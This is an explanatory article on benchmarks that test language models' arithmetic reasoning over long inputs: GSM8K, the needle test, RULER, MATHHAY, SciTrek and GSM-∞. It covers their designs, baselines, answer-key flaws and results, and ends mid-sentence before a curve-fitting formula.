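# Mathematical reasoning over long inputs in language models

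## What a long-input mathematics test is

A long-input mathematics test measures whether a language model can solve a mathematics problem when the facts it needs are in a much longer text. Researchers usually take a problem that the model solves easily without any surrounding text, add other material around it, and test the model again. People give a model the same kind of task when they provide a stack of company reports and ask how much revenue grew.

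*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of model abilities, reprints a typical school problem. Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the solver must find the total. She sold 24 clips in May, so the total is 72.

If the April sentence is moved to page 40 of a 300-page file of unrelated articles, the May sentence to page 210 and the question to the last page, the answer is still 72. But the model may now miss the May sentence and answer 48, use the April figure for another seller, such as a Natasha who sold 60 clips, and answer 90, or reply that the file does not contain enough information. When the model was given only the problem, a wrong answer could come only from misunderstanding it or miscalculating. Those mistakes remain possible in the long version, so researchers separate retrieval failures, where the model did not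 find or correctly read a fact, from reasoning failures, where it had every fact and still went wrong.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are on average a little shorter than English words. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, equates 200,000 tokens with roughly 150,000 words, and Willison (2023), in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, equates them with about 500 pages. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once. Input length is the number of tokens the model receives before it starts to answer. Papers usually give input length in thousands, so 128K means about 128,000 tokens.

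The two sentences about Natalia's sales are premises, meaning facts in the input that are needed to solve the problem. Everything else in the file, apart from the question, is filler. The sentence about Natasha is a distractor, which is filler so similar to a premise that the model could confuse the two. If the model writes out the halving and the addition before answering, those lines are its reasoning trace.

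Some systems use an external retriever, a separate search program that picks passages from a text and gives the model only those. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Research on long inputs also uses "retrieval" to mean the model's own ability to find and repeat text in its input. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing the two senses.

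### GSM8K

The clip problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Paid writers composed about 7,500 problems for training models and 1,000 for testing them. The solutions take two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and need nothing beyond early algebra. The team estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors.

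In 2021 these problems were hard for models. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) solved 20.6% of them after training on the set, and only 5.2% when it was trained to give the answer without intermediate steps. In what they called a naive extrapolation from the trend with model size, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the same method would need about 10<sup>16</sup> (ten million billion) parameters to reach 80%. A far smaller model has since passed 80%. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, gave five models 50 GSM8K problems each with no filler, and the models scored between 92% and 100%. One of the two that scored 92% was Qwen 2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters.

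GSM8K is therefore nearly too easy to measure the mathematical skill of current models, which makes it useful for long-input tests. Models of late 2026 prove research-level theorems, so if one gets a two-step sum wrong because the numbers are 170 pages apart, weak mathematics alone cannot explain the error. The problems are also short, and each has a single number as its answer, which a program can check.

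*GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimated the operation count of each test problem in the set, meaning the smallest number of arithmetic steps that leads to the answer. Most problems needed three or four steps. Only 26 needed exactly eight, which is too few for a reliable score at that level.

### Finding a sentence: the needle test and RULER

The best-known long-input test involves no mathematics. In 2023, Greg Kamradt hid one out-of-place sentence, the needle, in a long run of essays by the investor Paul Graham, the haystack, and had a model answer a question about it. The question was what the best thing to do in San Francisco is, and the needle gave the answer as eating a sandwich in Dolores Park (*LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent*, 2024).

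Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show GPT-4's recall on a grid of 15 input lengths, from 1K to 128K tokens, and 15 needle depths, from the top of the document to the bottom. Recall was perfect over most of the grid but weakened in the longest inputs when the needle was between 10% and 50% of the way down. Claude 2.1, tested on a finer grid of 35 depths and 35 lengths up to 200K tokens, became steadily less accurate as the input grew.

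Part of that loss had little to do with finding the relevant sentence. Anthropic ran its own version of the test and added one sentence to the prompt, so that Claude's reply began "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". The score rose from 27% to 98%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context prompt hack shows the weirdness of LLMs*, Anthropic explained that training had made the model reluctant to answer when the document gave the answer too little support, and a stray sentence about sandwiches offers little support. A low score on a long input can therefore reflect a model's reluctance to answer.

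By 2024 many models had near-perfect needle scores. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) wrote 13 tasks of four kinds for *RULER* to find weaknesses that those scores did not show. Some tasks hide several needles, such as "magic numbers" with different labels, and the model must return one or all of them. In variable tracking, one line sets X1 to 12345, a distant line sets X2 equal to X1, another sets X3 equal to X2, and the model must list every variable that holds 12345. In other tasks, the model must find the most frequent words in a long list or answer a question from one passage among many irrelevant ones.

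The team ran 17 models on 500 examples per task at each length. GPT-4 averaged 96.6% at 4K tokens and 81.2% at 128K. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 96.5% to 66.6%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell only from 96.7% to 94.4%. All 17 models had claimed windows of at least 32K, but only about half still scored above 85.6% at that length, the score the much weaker Llama 2 7B reached at 4K. A model can answer a needle question by copying text from the input, but on one word-counting task at 128K, more than 80% of Yi-34B's output was wrongly copied from the worked example at the start of the input.

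These are results on old models, and the retrieval part of RULER is no longer hard. *GSM* (2026), a paper on a new model design unrelated to GSM8K, reports near-perfect accuracy on three RULER retrieval tasks from 4K to 64K tokens for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, after training adapted it to the tasks. Zhang and colleagues found neither the needle test nor RULER in the main results tables of four flagship models released in 2026. Harder tests still separate models. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, among others, mostly at 128K tokens. Several did well on the easier settings, but every model's score fell sharply as the difficulty rose.

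These tests don't measure whether a model can calculate with what it finds. The needle question repeats part of the needle sentence, and the answer copies the rest. Variable tracking requires the model to follow links, but the value 12345 stays the same along the whole chain. Natalia's problem does require calculation, because its May premise gives no number, only "half as many", and the model must connect it with a sentence elsewhere and divide.

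The filler in these tests is also easy to recognise. Zhou and colleagues ran RULER's variable tracking task at 8,192 tokens with Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 100% when it read the whole input. When an external retriever first selected up to 2,048 tokens for the model to read, the model scored 82.4% with one kind of retriever and 98.4% with another. If a retriever can discard three quarters of the input and lower the score by only 1.6 points, the task does little to test how well the model reads long inputs.

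### What a test designer can vary

The test's designer chooses the input length, the position of the premises, and the kind of filler. The two sentences of the Natalia problem can be placed in an input of 3,000 tokens or 100,000. Position matters because many models do worse when a problem is in the middle of the input than at its end. The filler may be blank space, novels, news, or other arithmetic problems, whose numbers a model might use by mistake.

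The last setting is the number of premises and steps. Natalia's problem has two premises and two operations. In another GSM8K problem, Mrs. Lim got 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning, 82 yesterday evening and 18 fewer this morning than yesterday morning. She sold all but 24 gallons at $3.50 a gallon. Calculating her revenue, $616, takes five numbers and five operations. If those numbers are scattered through a long file, the model must find all five to get the right answer.

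Changing one setting without changing another is difficult. For example, filler inserted between two premises lengthens the input and also moves the premises apart. In some tests, lengthening the input also makes the problem harder. Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI systems, points to a task in which the model traverses a network of linked nodes. Lengthening the input requires enlarging the network, so a falling score may reflect the extra work rather than the extra text.

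### The short-input baseline

Measuring how much a long input reduces a model's accuracy requires a short-input baseline, which is the model's accuracy on the same problems with only the necessary text. Suppose a model answers 60% of a test's questions correctly with 128K tokens of input. If its baseline is also 60%, the added length has not reduced its accuracy, but if its baseline is 95%, the added length has reduced it by 35 percentage points.

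Not every benchmark reports a model's score on the relevant documents alone. *MATHHAY* (2024), a set of calculation questions over collections of real documents, presents Gemini 1.5 Pro's 51.26% at 128K tokens as evidence that the model struggles with mathematics over long inputs. But the model scored the same at 32K. The results table doesn't include that score for the relevant documents alone, so the questions may have been hard for the model at any length, or most of the drop in accuracy may have happened before 32K.

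*Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) tested models on the same true-or-false questions at different input lengths. Each question requires combining two facts. For example, given that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie, the model must work out whether Samantha is younger than Julian. The shortest inputs, at about 250 tokens, contained little besides the question and the two paragraphs with the key facts. The researchers then lengthened the inputs in stages to 3,000 tokens. Average accuracy across five models of that time, including GPT-4, fell from 0.92 to 0.68. The facts and the question stayed the same, so the added text must account for the 24-point drop.

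Researchers have used the same comparison on recent models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a model's technical report, describes a test that asks factual questions with and without added documents that do not contain the answers. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) applied the comparison to olympiad-level mathematics. In that study, gpt-oss-120b solved 73.8% of the problems when they were presented alone and 64.0% when a long passage of Shakespeare preceded them.

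The tests described so far differ a good deal in what they control.

| Test | Input length (tokens) | Position of premises | Filler | Premises and steps | Short-input baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle test, GPT-4 run | 1K–128K | 15 depths | essays | one premise, no calculation | no; shortest input is 1K |
| Hsieh and colleagues | 4K–128K | no scores by position | essays, repeated sentences, other needles, passages | number of needles and links varies | no; 4K serves as reference |
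| Levy and colleagues | 250–3,000 | start, middle, end or scattered | copies of the premises, similar paragraphs, book text | two premises | yes |
| *MATHHAY* | 32K–128K | start, middle, end and mixtures | documents, mostly on other topics | one to three steps | no |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8K–64K | middle or end | solved problems, unsolved problems, neutral prose | as in GSM8K | for five of nine models |

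Even with a baseline in hand, researchers can express the loss in different ways, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, average a model's scores at 2K, 4K and 6K tokens and call the result its base ability. Their LongScore is the relative change from there:

LongScore at length *l* = (score at *l* − base ability) / base ability

On a set of tasks that are mostly searching, question answering and summarising, Qwen2.5-14B had a base ability of 59.1 and averaged 40.7 over lengths from 8K to 128K, a loss of 31.1%. Llama3.1-8B started at 44.0 and averaged 36.3, a loss of 17.4%. The Qwen model is still the better choice for getting correct answers from long documents, but the Llama model kept more of its base ability, so someone comparing methods of training for long inputs would learn more from it.

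However, the base in this formula contains filler. Levy and colleagues found large drops in performance by 3,000 tokens, so a base score averaged over 2K to 6K tokens may already include part of the drop the formula is meant to measure. The same applies to RULER's 4K starting point.

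## Number questions built on real documents

People who give a model long documents at work often want a number that the documents do not state, such as the difference between two companies' cash flows. Hiding a GSM8K problem in a novel only imitates that task, so some researchers base their questions on real reports, web pages and scientific articles. They have less control over the test because these documents were not written for it. They also need correct answers to hundreds of questions that are not in any textbook.

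Experts can supply the answers. *MATHHAY* mentions DocMath-Eval (2023) and DocFinQA (2024). Experts annotated DocMath-Eval by hand to test numerical reasoning over documents with tables, up to 35K tokens long. DocFinQA tests financial reasoning over long documents. But expert work is slow to extend to longer inputs or new subjects, so the MATHHAY team, from Salesforce and Singapore Management University, had a language model write the questions.

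### A language model as question writer

The team first asked the model for ten topics, including financial markets, sports and farm economics, then for four subtopics of each and a set of search queries for every subtopic. The queries covered January to August 2024. One sample query was for the percentage change in Nvidia's stock price between May and August. The team kept the top search result for each query, then discarded pages with few distinct numbers or little information about named people, places and organisations.

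The team chose recent dates because a model trained on a document may answer from memory instead of using its input. This protection weakens over time, since the training data of models trained after 2024 may well include the same pages. But the process is automatic, so a researcher can rerun it with newer dates.

In the next stage, the model received one or more of the documents and listed the quantities in them, each with its object, date and place. It used these quantities to write a question that did not reveal the numbers, and a short Python program to calculate the answer. The team then gave a model the question and the documents, asked for a second program, and ran both programs. The team kept the question only if the two results agreed.

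Finally, the team inserted the relevant documents among documents from other queries, mostly on other topics, until the input reached 32K, 64K or 128K tokens. The questions fall into four types, depending on whether the solution takes one step or several and whether the premises are in one document or several.

| Task type | Example | Premises | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, one document | How much larger was a year's global warming relative to pre-industrial times than relative to 1991–2020? | 1.64°C, 0.76°C | 0.88 |
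| Several steps, one document | How many points did three Lakers players score together? | 33, 22, 20 | 75 |
| One step, several documents | By how much did Procter & Gamble's operating cash flow exceed Coca-Cola's? | $19.8 billion, $11.6 billion | 8.2 |
| Several steps, several documents | How far was the Golden State Warriors' three-point percentage in one game above Jrue Holiday's? | 26 of 41 shots, 44% | 19.4 |

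The arithmetic is no harder than in GSM8K. Even the basketball question in the last row takes only a division, which gives 63.4%, and a subtraction. In the temperature example, both premises are in the same sentence, so a model that finds one has practically found the other.

The finished set has 673 questions. The authors read 126 of these, not counting the ones they found to be wrong and removed. A question has 1.53 relevant documents on average, each about 4,190 tokens long. The relevant documents for a question therefore total around 6,400 tokens, which is a fifth of the shortest input and a twentieth of the longest.

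### Scores by length and by type of task

The team tested eight models of 2024. The table gives the percentage of all 673 questions that each answered correctly.

| Model | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.38 | 50.07 | 50.37 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.45 | 48.74 | 42.20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.26 | 52.30 | 51.26 |
| o1-preview | 48.59 | 49.18 | 49.03 |
| o1-mini | 48.59 | 46.06 | 35.66 |
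| GPT-4o-mini | 46.06 | 41.61 | 40.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.61 | 26.30 | 15.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.75 | 31.20 | 22.59 |

Quadrupling the input length lowered accuracy by four percentage points for GPT-4o, ten for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and thirteen for o1-mini. It halved Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy but did not lower that of Gemini 1.5 Pro or o1-preview.

For the stronger models, the type of question affected scores far more than input length did, at least between 32K and 128K. On the checked questions at 32K, GPT-4o scored 71.88% when one step and one document were enough, and 34.78% when the question needed several steps and several documents. This gap of 37 points is nine times what GPT-4o lost between 32K and 128K. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a gap of 36 points between the same two types. Qwen-2.5-7B had a gap of 40 points, but the added length also hurt its score seriously.

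The checked groups are small, however. Judging by the percentages, they contain 32 questions of the simplest type and 46 of the hardest, so one answer moves the score by two or three points. On the unchecked questions, GPT-4o's gap was narrower, at 28 points (73.00% against 45.18%), but still much wider than its loss from length. The comparison also leaves out any accuracy lost before 32K.

### The choice of position

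Before settling the design, the team tested GPT-4o-mini on part of the question set with the relevant documents in different positions. They put single documents at the beginning, middle or end of the input. They put pairs in six arrangements, such as both at the end or one at the beginning and one in the middle, and groups of three in four arrangements. GPT-4o-mini did worst with a single document in the middle, a pair split between the beginning and the middle, and all three documents at the beginning.

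The team then built the benchmark with those placements. The published scores therefore reflect positions that were unfavourable for at least one model, GPT-4o-mini, and users may get better results when the relevant report comes last. The placements may not be the worst ones for the other seven models, so they could slightly disadvantage GPT-4o-mini in the ranking.

A finer test evaluated GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with single documents placed at a range of depths. Accuracy was lower when the document was nearer the beginning, far from the question. This does not quite match the earlier trial, in which accuracy was lowest when a single document was in the middle.

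Placement depends on the number of documents, so comparing one-document with several-document questions also compares different positions. Comparisons among one-document questions avoid this problem because the document is always in the middle. On the checked one-document questions at 32K, GPT-4o scored 71.88% on those needing one step and 53.57% on those needing several, a gap of about 18 points.

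### How far to trust the questions and answers

The main results lack a short-input baseline, which would have taken little compute because the relevant documents average only about 6,400 tokens per question. The agreement check is only a partial substitute, since it shows that a model could reproduce the answer from the relevant documents alone but doesn't measure how well the tested models do so.

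The check is also better at catching calculation errors than a bad choice of premise. The prompt for the second program includes the question, the documents and the quantities already extracted from them, so both programs can start from the same wrong number.

Two of the eight sample questions in *MATHHAY* appear to be faulty in this way. One asks for the ratio of eBay's revenue in the second quarter of 2024 to "the monthly revenue in March 2024", without naming a company for the second figure. The listed answer is 32,500, which is eBay's $2.6 billion divided by $80,000. The $80,000 comes from an invented example in an article about calculating customer losses.

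The other question asks for Amazon's average *daily* revenue as a percentage of the combined 2023 revenue of Amazon and the beauty industry. Amazon's revenue is $1.6 billion a day and the combined revenue is $1,154.2 billion, so the answer is about 0.14%. The answer key lists 50.6%, the result of first multiplying the daily revenue by 365, so a model that read everything correctly and followed the wording would get no credit.

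GPT-4o's scores suggest that wrong answer keys are not the main cause of the low scores on questions that draw on several documents, although both faulty examples are of that kind. If they were, GPT-4o should have done better on the checked questions, where the authors had removed the wrong keys. At 32K, on questions with several steps and several documents, it scored 34.78% on the checked questions and 45.18% on the rest.

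The team defends the unchecked questions by showing that they rank the models in nearly the same order as the checked ones, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). This supports using the unchecked questions to compare models, but it does not establish what a perfect solver would score, because errors in the answer key could lower every model's score without changing the order.

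An answer that exactly matches the key counts as correct. GPT-4o judges the rest, because a model may write "$355 billion" where the program prints a twelve-digit number. GPT-4o was also one of the eight models tested. In a trial on 100 examples, its verdicts correlated almost perfectly with human ones. This makes a large bias unlikely, but a sample this small could miss a slight preference for its own answers.

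### Questions written as database queries

Li, Gurung and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Cited Most?*, avoid most of these problems by using a database to calculate the answers. In their benchmark, SciTrek, a model receives a collection of full scientific articles and answers questions about their titles, authors and references. The researchers store those details in tables and write each question as a query in SQL, the standard language for searching and calculating over databases.

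For example, the SciTrek query `SELECT MAX(author_count) FROM articles` returns the largest number of authors on any one article. Another query adds up the words in the titles of all articles with exactly 60 references, and for one collection the answer is 13. The database stores the word and reference counts, but the model has only the articles, so it must count the entries in every bibliography, pick out the articles with 60, and total the words in their titles. SciTrek often requires the model to produce numbers by counting, whereas MATHHAY mostly uses numbers printed in the text.

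The collections come from 662 articles in eight subjects, from biology to finance. The researchers started from two well-cited articles per subject and followed citations outwards. They then joined articles until the input reached 64K, 128K, 512K or 1M tokens. For each collection, they picked ten query templates at random from several hundred they had written, and filled in values where a template needed them. The templates cover aggregating (finding a maximum, a sum or an average), sorting, filtering, combinations of these, and questions about co-authorship or citations between the articles.

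A language model turned each SQL query into an English question. To check the wording, the researchers had the model turn the question back into SQL, and they kept the question only if both queries gave the same result. Of the queries, 82.9% passed this check, yielding 2,121 test questions and 19,543 training questions.

They also paid people to answer 120 of the questions from the tables. For 83.3% of them, at least two of three people gave the database's answer. Some questions about relations between articles were ambiguous, which explains part of the shortfall.

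The researchers ran 13 models on the full articles and again on the tables alone, which average about 2,000 tokens. They counted only exact matches as correct and averaged the scores over three runs. The table shows results for five of the models. Its full-text and tables-only columns cover the same collections.

| Model | Full text, 64K | Full text, 128K | Full text, 1M | Tables, 64K collections | Tables, 128K collections | Tables, 1M collections |
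|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.0 | 46.5 | too long | 95.2 | 87.8 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, Thinking | 53.3 | 42.0 | too long | 92.3 | 86.2 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.7 | 26.0 | not run | 91.7 | 83.5 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1 | 11.7 | 2.5 | 69.3 | 53.8 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, Instruct | 5.4 | 3.2 | too long | 29.8 | 21.2 | 4.2 |

The results on tables are the closest either benchmark comes to a short-input baseline. At 128K, o4-mini scored 41 points lower than it did on the same questions with tables. Sorting and adding alone can't explain a gap that large. But length doesn't explain all of it either, because the tables also remove the need to count references and authors.

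In a separate experiment, the researchers had a code-writing model, Qwen2.5-Coder, translate each question into SQL and ran the query on a database. With the correct tables, this method scored at least 86.8% at every length. When the same model first had to build the tables by reading the articles in pieces of 16K tokens, the score fell to between 25.6% and 38.4%. Extracting the details was therefore the main difficulty, even when the model read only a short piece at a time. At 1M tokens, this second version still scored 25.6%, ten times GPT-4.1's score from reading the whole input at once.

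The fall from 64K to 1M tokens is harder to interpret because longer inputs also contain more items to count, compare and sort. A 64K input contains about four articles and a 1M input about 46. GPT-4.1's score on the tables fell from 69.3% to 16.1% across the same collections, although the tables are far shorter than the articles. Much of its decline on the full text could therefore come from the larger number of items.

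Exact-match scoring also contributes to the decline, because it gives no credit to a list with one wrong entry. Many answers are lists, so the average correct answer grows from six words at 64K to 64 words at 1M. Over that range, GPT-4.1's exact-match score fell from 21.1% to 2.5%, while its F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer, fell from 36.0% to 19.6%.

The largest difference in the results is between models that write a reasoning trace and models that do not. At 64K, the Thinking version of Qwen3-30B beat the Instruct version, which is the same size, by 48 points. Some of this gap comes from the instructions, because the researchers told models without a thinking mode to answer with no intermediate steps. They also allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro only 512 tokens of thinking, so its scores should be read with care. In MATHHAY, by contrast, the answer form let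 every model write out its solution first, and the reasoning model o1-preview scored below GPT-4o at all three lengths.

### What went wrong in SciTrek, and what training changed

Li and colleagues read through 60 questions at 128K that every model had failed, ten for each kind of operation. Some models kept answering "NULL", the reply the prompt reserved for questions with no answer in the input. Qwen2.5-7B did so on nine of the ten aggregating questions. As when Claude 2.1 declined to answer in the needle test, these replies lower the score without showing whether the model could have found the facts. GPT-4.1 rarely answered "NULL", but it often answered in the wrong form, such as a list where the question asked for a single number.

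Negation was hard for all the models. The best model, o4-mini, correctly answered 18.9% of the 132 test questions with words such as "not" or "never". Most of these questions also involve relations between articles, such as counting the articles that are cited by others in the collection but cite none themselves. Without training on SciTrek, no model scored above 6.4% on those.

The reasoning traces of three open models show another kind of error. The models usually planned correctly to find the relevant articles, count the items and compare the counts. But they then stated a false number of references for an article and reasoned correctly from it, which looks like a retrieval failure. Still, counting 60 references is itself a small calculation, so reading and reasoning are harder to separate here than when a model copies a printed number. These 60 questions are also the hardest in the set,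 and errors on questions that only some models failed may have a different mix of causes.

To test whether training helps, the researchers trained three smaller models on 7,703 of the training questions, with inputs of up to 128K tokens. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to give the correct answer directly. Reinforcement learning let them write a reasoning trace and rewarded them for a correct final answer. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score rose from 2.5% to 19.8% with fine-tuning and to 32.9% with reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 3.3% to 15.4% and 23.8%, respectively. Gemma3-4B started at 1.0% and gained more from fine-tuning (11.6%) than from reinforcement learning (5.9%). Scores on sorting improved least.

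Part of the gain from reinforcement learning probably comes from the reasoning trace. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which had no training on SciTrek, scored 41.1% at 64K and 29.3% at 128K. Its combined score over the two lengths was about 31%, close to the trained Instruct version's 32.9%. The training and test questions can also share articles and query templates, so a higher test score may partly reflect familiarity with both.

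Results on other benchmarks are better evidence of a general improvement. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 35.4% to 45.1% on LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test over long documents. It reached only 36.1% and 36.8% after training on two other, larger collections of long-input questions. Fine-tuning raised the model's score on academic papers in Loong, a test whose questions span several documents, from 24.9 to 46.4 out of 100, but cut its LongBench v2 score to 13.3%. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning had trained the model to give short free-form answers like SciTrek's, which do not suit multiple choice.

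### What each design controls

MATHHAY isolates the effect of length better than SciTrek. It keeps the questions and their premises the same from 32K to 128K and adds only filler, whereas SciTrek's longer inputs also contain more articles to work through. MATHHAY also places the relevant documents at set positions. SciTrek spreads its premises over the whole collection, with titles and authors at the start of each article and references usually near the end.

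SciTrek's answers are more dependable than MATHHAY's because a database calculates them and every question corresponds to an explicit list of operations. Testing a model on SciTrek's tables also shows how well it does when the facts have already been extracted. A version of MATHHAY with only the relevant documents would be a fairer baseline than those tables, since the model would still have to find and read the numbers in ordinary text.

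MATHHAY's questions are closer to those people ask at work than Li and colleagues' questions are. Few researchers need the answers to questions like theirs, such as how many words there are in the titles of articles with 60 references. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are superficial but argue that a model that fails at simple filtering and sorting is unlikely to manage a more complex analysis. They also found the same operations in questions that experts wrote for other tests, including a question comparing the share of revenue that Apple and Samsung earn from phones.

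The newest models in either paper's results date from July 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would perform. Results on related tests suggest that these newer models would do better. In *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 65.43 on Loong, compared with 50.55 for the older DeepSeek-V3.1. Kimi K3 leads with 88.7% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, which requires models to combine information from documents of 10K to 100K tokens. However, AA-LCR is not specifically a test of mathematics, and a model can do well on it without having to count every reference in a set of articles.

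## Generated problems whose filler resembles the problem

Researchers who use real documents have little control over how many steps a question takes or how closely the surrounding text resembles the premises. A program that generates problems can set both, and its answers are reliable because it calculates them. Zhou and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, wrote such a program for GSM-∞ (also spelled GSM-Infinite). It produces grade-school arithmetic problems of any length with any number of steps, and the filler is more statements about the same kinds of animals, farms and numbers.

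### From a graph to a word problem

The program first draws a random graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a quantity, and an arrow from one quantity to another means the solver needs the first to calculate the second. The program then picks one quantity to ask about and turns the arrows into sentences. Here is a small problem in the style of GSM-∞, with six quantities.

| Quantity | What the problem states | Value |
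|---|---|---|
| Adult eagles in Bundle Ranch | 3 | 3 |
| Adult owls in Bundle Ranch | 2 times the adult eagles in Bundle Ranch | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| All adult animals in Bundle Ranch | nothing | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| Adult eagles in Hamilton Farm | 5 fewer than all adult animals in Bundle Ranch | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| Newborns per adult eagle in Hamilton Farm | 2 | 2 |
| All newborns in Hamilton Farm | nothing (this is the question) | 4 × 2 = 8 |

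Two of the four operations appear in the text, as "2 times" and "5 fewer". The other two, adding the eagles to the owls and multiplying the eagles by their newborns, are implied. The solver has to know what a total is, and the prompt includes the rule that any animals the problem does not mention do not exist. The program creates implied operations by leaving the arrows that lead into a total out of the text. Many GSM8K problems also have implied operations. If Mary earns $20 in the morning and $25 in the afternoon, a question about her earnings for the day requires addition without mentioning it.

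Implied multiplication needs a quantity that connects three things, such as newborns, eagles and a farm. Quantities that connect only two, such as eagles and a farm, can imply only addition and subtraction. GSM-∞'s Medium set uses only two-part quantities, while its Hard set also uses three-part ones. A third set, Symbolic, has no story, only statements such as "V705804 = V437110 + 1", and the model must list every variable with a given value. The task was originally to find the value of a single variable, but strong models wrote such long solutions that they reached their output limits before the arithmetic became too hard for them.

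The newborn problem is a forward problem, because the solver works from the starting numbers to a total. To make a reverse problem, the program calculates every value, hides one of the starting numbers and states a later result instead. Suppose the problem states that there are 8 newborns, and the solver has to find the number of adult eagles in Bundle Ranch. If there are *x* eagles, there are 2*x* owls, 3*x* adults in all and 3*x* − 5 eagles in Hamilton Farm. Each eagle in Hamilton Farm has two newborns, so 2(3*x* − 5) = 8 and *x* = 3. GSM-∞ uses reverse problems to produce implied subtraction and division. If the number of newborns per eagle also depended on *x*, the equation would contain *x*² and could have two solutions. The program picks its unknown so that this rarely happens, and discards the problems where it still does.

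The program finds the operation count by listing the quantities that lead to the answer in an order in which the solver could calculate them. It then generates many graphs and keeps those with exactly the count the researcher wants. However, the published counts include steps that aren't arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues print three sample problems labelled as having five operations, and each takes only one or two calculations. Some of the other steps just give one quantity the same value as another. A GSM-∞ problem with ten operations may therefore require fewer than ten calculations.

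The sentences come from templates with three settings: animals in zoos and farms, teachers in school districts, and awards at film festivals. The team avoided the names of real people and places so that outside knowledge would not affect the answers. It also replaced phrases such as "South Zoo's Penguin" with "Penguin in South Zoo", because the possessives could mislead models. Llama 3.1 8B scored about the same in all three settings.

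### Filler that depends on the problem

To lengthen a problem, the program adds quantities that depend on the original ones. The example could gain these three statements:

- The number of adult owls in South Zoo equals 4 times the number of adult owls in Bundle Ranch.
- The number of adult parrots in South Zoo equals the number of adult eagles in Hamilton Farm plus 7.
- The number of newborns per adult owl in South Zoo equals the number of newborns per adult eagle in Hamilton Farm plus 1.

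The new values are 24, 11 and 3. Nothing in the original problem depends on South Zoo, so the answer is still 8. The program can keep adding such statements until the input reaches the required length, as long as no arrow leads from the filler into the original graph. Implied operations make this condition easy to break by mistake. For example, if the new owls and their young lived in Hamilton Farm, they would count towards its total and change the answer.

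Zhou and colleagues found that the premises were harder for an external retriever to find when most of the filler quantities were linked directly to the original quantities, since the filler then repeats names that appear in the premises. They call this layout a spider topology. Linking the filler quantities to one another did not make the premises harder to find. In their sample problem from the Hard set, only three of the twelve statements are needed. GSM-DC, another test that builds its problems from graphs, also adds distractors of this kind.

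### Can an external retriever find the premises?

The team used three kinds of filler to compare giving Llama 3.1 70B the whole 8K-token input with using the two retrieval methods the team had used on RULER. One method ranks pieces of the input by how similar in meaning they are to the question and passes on the most similar. The other lets the model write new search queries as it works, for up to ten rounds.

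GSM-∞ compared its own filler with two other kinds. The first was stock sentences such as "The sky is blue." For the second, GPT-4o wrote a mock documentary commentary on random problems, which occasionally mentioned variables in nonsensical ways. With both, Llama did better when it saw only what the retriever selected. With GSM-∞'s own filler, it did far better when it read everything, on both Medium and Hard problems. In one GSM-∞ problem, the retriever's ranking mixed the premises in with the filler. In RULER's variable tracking task, the same method ranked the necessary pieces clearly ahead of the rest.

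In the newborn problem, for example, the question is about newborns in Hamilton Farm. The sentence about owls in Bundle Ranch is a premise, but it mentions neither newborns nor Hamilton Farm. The third filler sentence mentions both, so a search for text that resembles the question is likely to rank it above the premise.

A high score on a test padded with essays or stock sentences is therefore poor evidence that a model can pick out the right statements from similar ones. These tests can still show whether a model copes with irrelevant text, since Llama's accuracy fell when the filler was sentences about the sky, which the retriever could discard. A simple remedy may be to search the input first and give the model less text.

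A retriever can also fail for reasons other than similar filler. On RULER's task of finding the most common words in a list, Llama scored 95.2% at 32K tokens with the full input and less than 8% with either version of retrieval, because a model can't count words the retriever leaves out. The comparison of three fillers largely rules out this explanation for GSM-∞, since retrieval worked at the same input length when the filler was unrelated. Still, the experiment used one retriever and one model, and a better search method might separate the problem's statements from the filler.

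### Scoring accuracy over many operation counts

A model's accuracy on GSM-∞ depends heavily on the operation count, so the paper combines the model's results at many counts into one score, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots accuracy in percent against operation count, from two operations to the point where accuracy drops below 5%.

Suppose a model scores 100% at two operations, 80% at four, 40% at six, 10% at eight and 3% at ten. The counts are two apart, so the area is about 2 × (100 + 80 + 40 + 10) = 460. The 3% result adds nothing because it is below 5%. The score has no maximum, and perfect accuracy at one more operation count adds 100 points.

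Accuracy usually stays near 100% for small operation counts, then falls quickly and levels off near zero. A standard formula for such an S-shaped curve is

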